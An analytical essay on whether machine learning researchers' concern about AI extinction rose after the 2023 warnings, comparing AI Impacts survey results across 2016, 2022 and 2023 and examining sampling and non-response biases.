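# Did Machine Learning Researchers Become More Concerned About AI Catastrophe After 2023?

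## The people surveyed, the meaning of concern, and the events of 2023

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about whether such systems could one day cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In May 2023 the disagreement became very public. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI systems, announced that he had left Google and spoke openly about the dangers. Later that month, some of the most cited computer scientists signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. These events don't show whether the thousands of less famous researchers who write the field's papers also became more concerned, by how much, or why.

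Any rise in concern is hard to explain because two plausible causes arrived within months of each other. One is faster progress. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI (2022) released as a free research preview, and GPT-4, the stronger model that followed, may have convinced researchers that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. The other is endorsement by senior researchers. Hearing Hinton say publicly that people should take the risk of catastrophe seriously may have led some researchers who dismissed the idea in 2022 to reconsider.

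OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the first of that year's two big open letters is dated 22 March, so even a monthly survey would probably not have measured opinion between them. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the main repeated survey of the field in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. Both candidate causes fall between those surveys, as do several other events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, lists Google's Bard, Bing's chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude among the year's launches, and mentions that governments had begun to discuss regulation. Any of these could be a confound, meaning something other than the proposed cause that could have produced the same change.

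The evidence shows what researchers say in surveys, letters and interviews, which may differ from what they privately believe. This matters most for the endorsement explanation. If Hinton's departure made it more respectable for researchers to voice worries they already had, expressed concern would rise without anyone changing their mind.

### Who the researchers are

In most of this evidence, a machine learning researcher is someone who recently published a paper at a leading venue. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote to roughly 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that it found email addresses for 20,066 authors,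 of whom 2,778 answered.

Many of these people are early in their careers. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. In the 2025 journal version of the same paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that only 10.3% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents are experts in building AI systems, but that does not make them good at forecasting where the technology might lead.

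AI safety specialists, who study how to keep advanced systems from doing harm, hold quite different views from academics and industry staff. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The safety group had about ten members at most, largely from a single Cambridge fellowship, so I would not rely on the exact averages, but the gap is wide.

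The results therefore depend heavily on how a survey recruits its respondents. A survey that recruited through safety workshops would report a more worried field than AI Impacts does, even if nobody's opinion had changed. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that specialists are probably more likely than others to respond, but she takes the 10.3% as a rough ceiling on specialists' share of the respondents.

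Some staff at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish at the same conferences as the people surveyed, but industry researchers were underrepresented among the replies. Grace and colleagues checked samples of people who had and had not answered in 2023, and found industry researchers only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. "Industry" also covers far more than the leading laboratories, so the survey is weak evidence about opinion inside them.

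Polls of the general public are even less direct evidence of researchers' concern. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. AI Impacts instead asks researchers for probabilities, and there is no sound way to convert one kind of answer into the other.

### Five measures of concern

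A claim that researchers have become "more concerned" could be based on any of five measurements. AI Impacts has collected data on all five, though not in every year.

Some of the survey's questions use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, called timelines, do not measure concern, since a researcher can expect HLMI within ten years and look forward to it.

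| Measure | What AI Impacts asked | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | Chance that HLMI, once it exists, has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example | 2016, 2022, 2023 |
| | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 2022, 2023 |
| Share giving at least 10% | No separate question: a count of the answers to the two above | As above |
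| Agreement that the risk matters | Whether an argument about misaligned goals points at an important problem | 2016, 2022, 2023 |
| Support for more safety research | How much society should prioritise such research, compared with the present | 2016, 2022, 2023 |
| Support for slowing AI | Which speed of AI progress would make the respondent most optimistic for humanity | 2023 |

Every respondent divides 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each also receives one randomly assigned question about extinction or disempowerment. One version covers any such outcome from AI advances, another covers only outcomes that follow from human inability to control AI, and a third, new in 2023, adds a limit of 100 years. A researcher who moves HLMI from 2110 to 2060 has a reason to raise the 100-year figure, because more of the danger now falls within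 the 100 years. The same researcher has no such reason to change an answer that already assumes HLMI or has no end date, so much earlier timelines are consistent with an unchanged probability of extinction.

Agreement that the risk matters is a looser form of concern. The AI Impacts question presents an argument from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, that a capable system may pursue a badly specified goal at the expense of things people care about: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A respondent can call this a very important problem while thinking catastrophe unlikely, because the stakes are so high. In Field's survey, for example, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares total 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least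 a fifth of them agreed with both.

Support for safety research is an even looser measure of concern. AI Impacts defines safety research as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, with examples ranging from long-term existential risk to making algorithms easier to interpret. In 2023, half the respondents also saw an example about bias. Somebody who answers "much more" may be thinking of unfair hiring software. Answers are also relative to current effort, so a researcher whose views hadn't changed could stop asking for more once the field had grown.

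The question about speed has no counterpart in the published 2022 results, so it cannot show a change between the two years. It is also about what would make people hopeful, which is quite different from whether they would support a pause.

Suppose a researcher in 2022 expects HLMI in forty years and gives a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. By late 2023, she expects HLMI in fifteen years. She still says 5%, because she never thought the danger depended on the date, but she now wants much more safety research because there is less time to do it. She would not slow AI down, because she works on medical imaging and wants the benefits soon.

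### Averages, fresh samples and panels

The results use two kinds of average. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 15.4%. If the most worried researcher lowers their answer from 60% to 20%, the mean falls to 7.4%, but the median stays at 5% and the share giving at least 10% stays at two in five. If instead the researcher at 10% lowers their answer to 8%, that share drops to one in five, while the median stays the same and the mean falls only to 15%.

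Real answers are lopsided in the same way. AI Impacts reports that the median answer to the general extinction question in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is sensitive to how worried the most worried people are.

The AI Impacts survey is a repeated cross-section, in which a fresh sample answers the same questions each round. The people invited in 2022 had published in 2021, and those invited in 2023 had published in 2022. Because the survey doesn't follow individuals, a rise in average concern could mean that researchers changed their minds or that newcomers who were more worried joined the field, and the averages alone can't distinguish the two. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Grace said in October 2025 that its results were still to come.

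A panel surveys the same people more than once, so it can show whether individuals changed their minds. AI Impacts set one up alongside its 2022 survey by contacting everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a related one that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. That comparison ends a few months before ChatGPT was released. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists and other experts, but it began well after 2023. Neither panel has responses from the same researchers both before and after spring 2023.

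### Chronology, 2022 to 2023

- 12 June to 3 August 2022: AI Impacts surveys authors from NeurIPS and ICML.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March 2023: date on the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, announces it to the institute's newsletter subscribers on 31 March.
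- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton confirms his departure from Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) appears the next day.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announces the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- 5 to 24 October 2023: AI Impacts surveys authors from six venues, with most invitations going out on 15 October.

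## The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 compared

In October 2023, machine learning researchers expected human-level AI 13 years sooner than they had in the summer of 2022. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly bad, hardly changed, and their average estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome fell. These answers come from AI Impacts, which ran the only large survey with nearly identical questions for the field before and after early 2023. However, few people answered the extinction questions in 2022, so a modest rise in concern could have gone undetected.

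### Who answered, and which questions they saw

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. For the 2022 round, Grace and colleagues split these researchers at random between their own survey and another team's, so only half were eligible for an invitation. The response rate was 17% in 2022 (738 people) and 15% in 2023 (2,778 people). The 2023 survey covered six venues, but 58% of its respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their answers closely resembled everyone else's. The extra venues are therefore unlikely to account for much of the difference between the two years.

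Each respondent sees only a random selection of the questions and, where a question has several wordings, a random one of them. This keeps the questionnaire short (about 16 minutes in 2023). Because the people who answer a given question are a random subset of everyone who took part, a small number of answers makes a result noisier but doesn't bias it. Only 149 of the 738 people in the 2022 survey answered the general question about extinction, compared with 1,321 people in 2023.

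### The probability of extinction

In the general question, respondents estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A narrower version covers only cases where this results from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". No respondent answered both. The table gives the results Grace and colleagues report for each year, then the change in the mean, with an uncertainty range calculated from their figures. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the answers spread around the mean.

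| Question | 2022 | 2023 | Change in mean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Mean 15.7%, SD 22.1, median 5%, 149 answers | Mean 16.2%, SD 23, median 5%, 1,321 answers | +0.5 (−3.3 to +4.3) |
| Inability to control AI | Mean 20.5%, SD 26.2, median 10%, 162 answers | Mean 19.4%, SD 26, median 10%, 661 answers | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.4) |

The intervals come from the standard formula for a difference between two means. With s for the standard deviation and n for the number of answers in each year, the 95% interval is:

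difference ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

On the general question, the mean rose by 0.5 points from 2022 to 2023, with a 95% margin of error of 3.8 points. The standard error of the change is √(22.1²/149 + 23²/1,321) = √(3.28 + 0.40) = 1.92, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of error.

The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 4. A 4-point rise would be substantial, taking the average researcher's estimate from roughly 16% to 20%. The survey therefore detects no rise but does not rule one out. The true increase would have had to be more than 5 points for the survey to have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result.

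Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small 2022 sample of 149 respondents. Even if AI Impacts had surveyed every machine learning researcher in 2023, the margin of error would have shrunk only from 3.8 points to 3.5.

The narrower question adds a little evidence because different people answered it. If concern changed by the same amount on both questions, the best combined estimate, which gives more weight to the more precise result, is a fall of 0.2 points, with an interval from −3.0 to +2.7. A rise of more than about 3 points fits poorly with the two results together. These intervals account only for chance in who answered, not for the possibility that worried people were more willing to reply in one year than in the other.

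The 2023 survey added a version of the question with a 100-year limit. Its 655 answers had a mean of 14.4% (SD 22.2) and a median of 5%. Earlier timelines should affect this version most, but there is no 2022 figure to compare it with.

### "Extremely bad" outcomes

Since 2016, the surveys have asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible outcomes for the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The direct questions about extinction were added later. The table shows the average probability respondents gave each outcome in all three rounds, using figures from AI Impacts.

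| Long-run effect of HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The same method gives the margin for a change in shares, with p(1 − p) in place of s². With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the two terms are 0.48 × 0.52/559 and 0.38 × 0.62/2,704, which give a margin of 4.5 points. The share therefore fell by between about 5.5 and 14.5 points, a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

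The fall in the mean is also too large to be due to chance. Answers must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how much they can vary. For a mean of m, the largest possible standard deviation is √(m(100 − m)), which would occur if everybody answered either 0% or 100%. This maximum is 34.7 points for 2022 and 28.6 for 2023. Even with these unrealistically large values, the margin of error on the 5-point fall is only 3.1 points.

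The mean was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Taken at face value, the fall after 2022 means that researchers became less worried during the months in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and Hinton left Google. But 2022 is the odd year out, so either concern rose over six years and fell back within about fourteen months, or the people who answered this question in 2022 were unusually worried.

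The second reading seems more likely. Only 559 of the 738 people who took part in 2022 answered the question, against 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023, so less concerned people may have dropped out of the 2022 survey before reaching it. Answers to the general question about extinction also showed no comparable drop, since a fall of 5 points lies outside the interval for that question. The fall shouldn't be given much weight, but it is not evidence that concern rose.

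The average probability that researchers gave to an outcome that is bad on balance, but not extremely bad, rose from 14% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 18% in 2023. Adding the two bad categories together gives 23%, 31% and 27%. Researchers in 2023 were therefore more pessimistic overall than those in 2016, but they put the extra probability on outcomes short of catastrophe. The median probability of an extremely good outcome also fell, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and stayed there in 2023.

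Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that one in ten gave it at least 25%. Most respondents in 2023 (64%) gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. Of the 68.3% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

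The most cited researchers were about as worried as respondents overall. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59.0% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with over 10,000. Among those with 20 or more years in their field, the figure was 48.0%. But respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a higher probability, with a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. This may be because thinking about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people think about it more.

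### Why the median stayed at 5%

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This is weak evidence that the typical researcher's view is stable, because people asked for a small probability tend to give round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%. When many answers are the same number, the median can stay at that number even if a lot of people change their minds.

The 2023 results show how much answers could rise without changing the median. Since 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%, about 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%. Presumably most of them said exactly 5%. If 100 such researchers lined up from least to most worried, the first 42 would have said less than 5%, the next 20 about 5%, and the last 38 at least 10%. The median is halfway between the answers of the 50th and 51st people, who are both in the 5% group. Eleven members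 of that group could double their answers to 10%, and the median would still be 5%.

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points, while the median didn't change.

Medians can also exaggerate the difference between answers to two questions. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. For the question about losing control of AI, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. The second median is twice the first, although the shares differ by only four percentage points.

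In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts stresses that the median probability of extinction or something similar has been at least 5% on every version of the question in every published round. That is good evidence that concern is widespread among researchers, but it shows little about whether concern rose or fell. The means and the share of respondents giving at least 10% are much more informative about that.

### What did change: timelines

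The survey could detect a large shift in opinion, and it did so on timelines. AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues ask each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fit a smooth curve to the three points, and average the curves across respondents. The forecast date is the year in which the average curve reaches the stated probability.

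| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |

The forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that second period, the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The two milestones are logically nearly the same, yet their 2023 forecasts were 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Wording clearly has a large effect on the dates, but it matters less to the change between 2022 and 2023, since both wordings stayed the same and both dates moved earlier.

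These shifts are too large to attribute to chance. Grace and colleagues tested them on the half of the sample asked to name a year for a given probability, using a method that sets aside the most extreme answers at each end. The date for HLMI moved 12.5 years earlier, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The date for full automation of labour moved 37.5 years earlier, though the interval is very wide, from 13 to 62.

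The other half of the sample gave a probability for a given year, which tends to produce later forecasts. In 2023, this half put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 17 years for the people who named a year. Both figures are below the 37 years that the two halves combined gave in 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates doesn't depend on which way of asking is better.

The shift was uneven. Respondents' forecast for the automation of their own job, AI researcher, moved about 22 years earlier (interval 9 to 35), while their forecast for truck drivers barely moved. AI Impacts also asked in both years about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was just one year. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only two years earlier. Researchers' view of the long run changed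 most, and many who had expected human-level AI in the second half of the century now expected it sooner.

The 2023 forecast for HLMI is 14 years earlier than the 2016 forecast, but later respondents expected 15 of the 18 tasks covered in the 2016 paper to take longer than the 2016 respondents had. Part of the change between 2022 and 2023 may therefore be a correction to unusually late forecasts in 2022. This applies especially to full automation of labour, for which the 2016 date lies between the other two, and much less to HLMI, for which the 2016 and 2022 dates are almost identical.

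Expectations about what would happen after HLMI hardly changed across the three surveys, although respondents in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those in 2022 did. In every survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI was 10% each time. These stable expectations fit with the nearly unchanged answers to the questions about extinction, which set no deadline.

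### Support for safety research rose before ChatGPT

Researchers became much keener on AI safety research, but mostly before 2023. AI Impacts asked how much more or less society should prioritise it than it did at the time.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
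| *More or much more* | *49%* | *68%* | *70%* |

AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 total as 69%, and Grace and colleagues later gave it as 68%, presumably because of rounding. The rise from 49% in 2016 (167 answers) to 68% in 2022 (263 answers) is clearly real, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 28 points. The further rise to 70% in 2023 (1,329 answers) could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from −4 to +8 points.

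Almost all of the change from 2016 to 2022 was in the strongest answer, "much more", which rose from 14% to 33%. The share saying "more" was 35% in both years, while "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. "Much more" rose by only one point in 2023, although it still had plenty of room to grow.

Nearly all of the 21-point increase between the 2016 and 2023 surveys had happened by the time the 2022 survey closed on 3 August of that year. That was almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and nine months before Hinton left Google, so neither event can have caused the earlier rise. Somebody who saw only the 2016 and 2023 figures might mistakenly credit the events of 2023 with the whole increase. The surveys can't show when opinion moved between 2016 and 2022, or whether it moved gradually.

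Because the answers are relative to current effort, any growth in safety research between 2022 and 2023 could have hidden some increase in support.

Answers about Stuart Russell's argument on badly specified goals also changed little between 2022 and 2023, and not in a consistent direction. The share who called the problem very important or among the most important in the field fell from 58% to 54%, and the share choosing the top category fell from 21% to 13%. But the share who said it was not a real problem or not an important one also fell, from 18% to 14%. The share who thought it more valuable to work on this problem today than on other problems in AI rose from 27% to 31%, while the share who thought it less valuable fell from 40% to 30%. In both years, 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. As with safety research, the bigger change came earlier. According to Grace and colleagues,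 respondents in 2022 rated the problem as more important, urgent and difficult than those in 2016 had.

The warnings of 2023 don't seem to have made researchers much less dismissive of other people's fears. AI Impacts asked how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. The share who answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023. The share who answered "not much" or "hardly at all" was 17% in 2022 and 16% in 2023. So five months after the statement on extinction, more than half of respondents still attributed such concerns largely to misunderstanding. The question covers concerns of every kind, though, and respondents might have had the general public in mind rather than researchers such as Hinton.

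### No majority for slowing down

In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affects all projects equally. Of the 675 people whose answers it reports, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster".

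34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster. The gap of 3.7 points has a margin of error of about 6.4 points, so the survey doesn't show which group is larger in the field as a whole. Those who preferred faster progress held stronger views, with three times as many people choosing "much faster" as "much slower".

These answers can't show a change because there is no 2022 figure, but they do show that the March 2023 letter's call for a pause was far from a consensus view among researchers seven months later. At least 70% of respondents wanted more safety research and only about half that share wanted less AI, so someone can want the first without the second. The two questions went to different random subsets of the same sample.

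### The 2024 survey

The 2024 round should show whether opinion moved in the year after researchers had absorbed the warnings, but its results still appear to be unpublished. In July 2025, the online forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked for anything more recent than the 2023 figures, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. The organisers' *FAQ* still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026.

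Other researchers were still relying on the 2023 round in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an April review of forecasting methods, uses that round's date of 2047 for HLMI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, takes both its extinction question and its benchmark for AI researchers from the 2023 round. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The study notes that the audience was self-selected and that AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys. Without the 2024 results, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the later date.

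AI Impacts has released little from its 2024 survey, and all of it concerns people who declined to take part. The invitation included a link they could use to explain why. Of the tens of thousands of people contacted, twelve did so, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

If as many people answered the general extinction question in 2024 as in 2023, with a similar spread of answers, the margin of error on the change between those two years would be about 1.8 points. That is less than half the margin on the change from 2022 to 2023, so a rise of 2 or 3 points after October 2023 should be detectable. A bigger sample in 2024 can't make up for the small one in 2022, though, so the best available figure for what researchers thought about extinction before ChatGPT will still rest on 149 people.

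## How sampling and wording affect the AI Impacts comparison

Most of the known problems with the AI Impacts surveys affect 2022 and 2023 in much the same way, so they distort the measured level of concern more than the change between the two years. The clearest exception is the share of people who started the survey but didn't finish it, which fell from 27% in 2022 to 5% in 2023. If those who dropped out in 2022 were less worried than those who finished, the 2022 figures are too high, and concern could have risen by a point or two without the comparison showing it.

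### How a bias can cancel out

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. Its size depends on the response rate, r, and on the gap between the average answer of respondents, R, and the average that non-respondents would have given, N:

bias = (1 − r) × (R − N)

The survey's response rates were 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If respondents in both years put the chance of extinction 5 percentage points higher, on average, than non-respondents would have, the survey would overstate the field's average by 4.15 points in 2022 and 4.25 points in 2023. These errors would mostly cancel in a comparison of the two years, so the measured change would be off by only 0.1 points.

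The measured change between the surveys is distorted if the gap in concern between respondents and non-respondents changes. If respondents were 6 points more worried than non-respondents in 2022 but only 1 point more worried in 2023, the overstatement of concern would shrink from about 5 points to about 0.9. A real rise of 4 points would then look like almost no change. Assessing the change therefore requires checking whether the two surveys differed at any step from the invitation to the published average.

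### The invitation and the payment

AI Impacts writes to authors individually instead of circulating a link, so enthusiasts can't pass the survey around. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace and colleagues sent an advance notice and at least four reminders, and offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The emails did include some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so a recipient could work out that the survey would ask about risk.

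Of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses, 3,270 opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question. This response rate, about 15%, is normal for such a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton that found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to over 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%. A normal rate doesn't show that the people who answered were typical, though.

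In October 2023, AI Impacts first tried the survey on two random groups of 1,003 authors, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

It is unclear whether respondents in 2022 had the same incentive. The AI Impacts write-up of that survey doesn't mention payment, and Grace says only that her team has experimented over the years with how much to pay. If the 2023 offer was more generous, it probably attracted more people with no particular interest in AI risk, which would lower average concern in 2023 and hide part of any rise. But the response rate fell slightly between the two surveys, so there was no large influx of such people. AI Impacts used the pilot to compare response rates. Comparing the two groups' answers could also show whether payment changes the results, although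 groups that small would reveal only a large difference.

Some people may also respond because they recognise the organisers. In 2022, Grace sent invitations under different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. She reports in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that 8–9% of recipients responded to each combination of logos before reminders. She adds that this was not a careful experiment, but it suggests that famous names weren't why people took part in 2022.

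By October 2023 the survey was much better known, because the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Vox* had all cited the 2022 results. This publicity could have attracted worried researchers and put off sceptical ones, making concern appear to rise. AI Impacts found no rise, so if this happened, concern must have fallen. If the publicity instead made sceptics keener to respond, it would have hidden a real rise.

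### Dietterich's objection and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that "many of the questions are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that HLMI will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answers to those questions could support an alarming conclusion, and would rather see funding for careful analysis of each risk.

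Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because its questions about extinction don't specify how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she rarely answers requests for extra work from people she doesn't know. She suspects the survey attracts junior people and those keen to be heard. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

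Mitchell is partly right about seniority. In the same check that revealed the shortage of industry researchers, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. They found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as invited authors in general. But highly cited respondents were about as worried as everybody else, so their lower response rate makes little difference to the averages. Women were also only 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but only about one in ten researchers in either group were women.

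Some critics suspect that AI Impacts' funding influenced its questions. The group has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the group has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money is spent on paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. The funding could affect the comparison only if it influenced the two surveys differently.

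Dietterich's objection is more serious, since he declined because of his opinions. If researchers who share his view decline while worried researchers answer, the survey will overstate concern. Grace gives three main replies in the *FAQ*.

Few people left the 2023 AI Impacts survey after seeing its questions. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 answered nothing. They could look at only three pages before the survey required an answer, and extinction came up only on the third. Even if all 492 had stayed and put the chance of extinction at 0%, the mean for the general extinction question would have fallen only from 16.2% to roughly 13.8%.

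She also points out that very few people quit the 2023 survey partway through. Even if everyone who quit or skipped an extinction question had been among the least worried people in the sample, the median would still have been 5%.

Her best reply is that the median chance of extinction was also 5% among respondents who had given "a little" thought ("It has come up in conversation a few times") or "very little" to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to promote a view of it, so activists can't be the reason the median is as high as 5%.

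This is convincing about activists, but removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't correct for the absence of well-informed sceptics such as Dietterich, who has presumably thought about AI risk a good deal.

More importantly, these replies support the level of concern in 2023, not the change since 2022. To support the change, we would need the average answer in each year from respondents who had thought little about the issue. A mean would be preferable, since a median can stay at 5% while many people revise their answers. The check for differences between respondents and nonrespondents also comes from 2023, so it can't show whether the two groups became more or less alike.

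Dietterich's comment that the questions took an existential-risk perspective "as in previous years" suggests that this bias may be fairly stable. A researcher who refuses the survey every time for the same reason raises its estimate of concern in each round but doesn't affect the change between rounds. The comparison would be distorted only if such refusals became more or less common between summer 2022 and autumn 2023. That is possible, given how heated the debate had become, but the evidence for it is anecdotal.

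### Who gave up in 2022

Grace's reassurance about drop-out holds for 2023 but not for 2022. In 2023, 2,650 of 2,778 respondents finished the survey, compared with only 536 of 738 in 2022. The higher drop-out in 2022 may be partly because AI Impacts gave a slightly longer questionnaire to people who had taken part in earlier surveys.

Suppose that the people who left the survey early, in either year, would have put the chance of extinction at 8% on average, about half the figure for those who answered. Including them would lower the 2022 mean from 15.7% to 13.6%, but the 2023 mean only from 16.2% to 15.8%. The rise between the two years would grow from 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

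The 8% is only an illustration. People may abandon a survey because they are bored or busy, and if those who left were as worried as those who finished, the published comparison needs no correction. AI Impacts has released anonymised data from 2022, so researchers could look for signs of a difference by comparing the two groups' early answers.

Grace's worst-case test, which leaves the 2023 median unchanged, gives a very different result for 2022. Of the 738 respondents, 559 answered the question about five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI. The test makes the extreme assumption that the other 179 were the least worried people in the sample. The median for all 738 would then be the answer about a third of the way up the 559 answers, ranked from lowest to highest. A quarter of those answers were 0%, so the median could have been anywhere from just above 0% to 5%.

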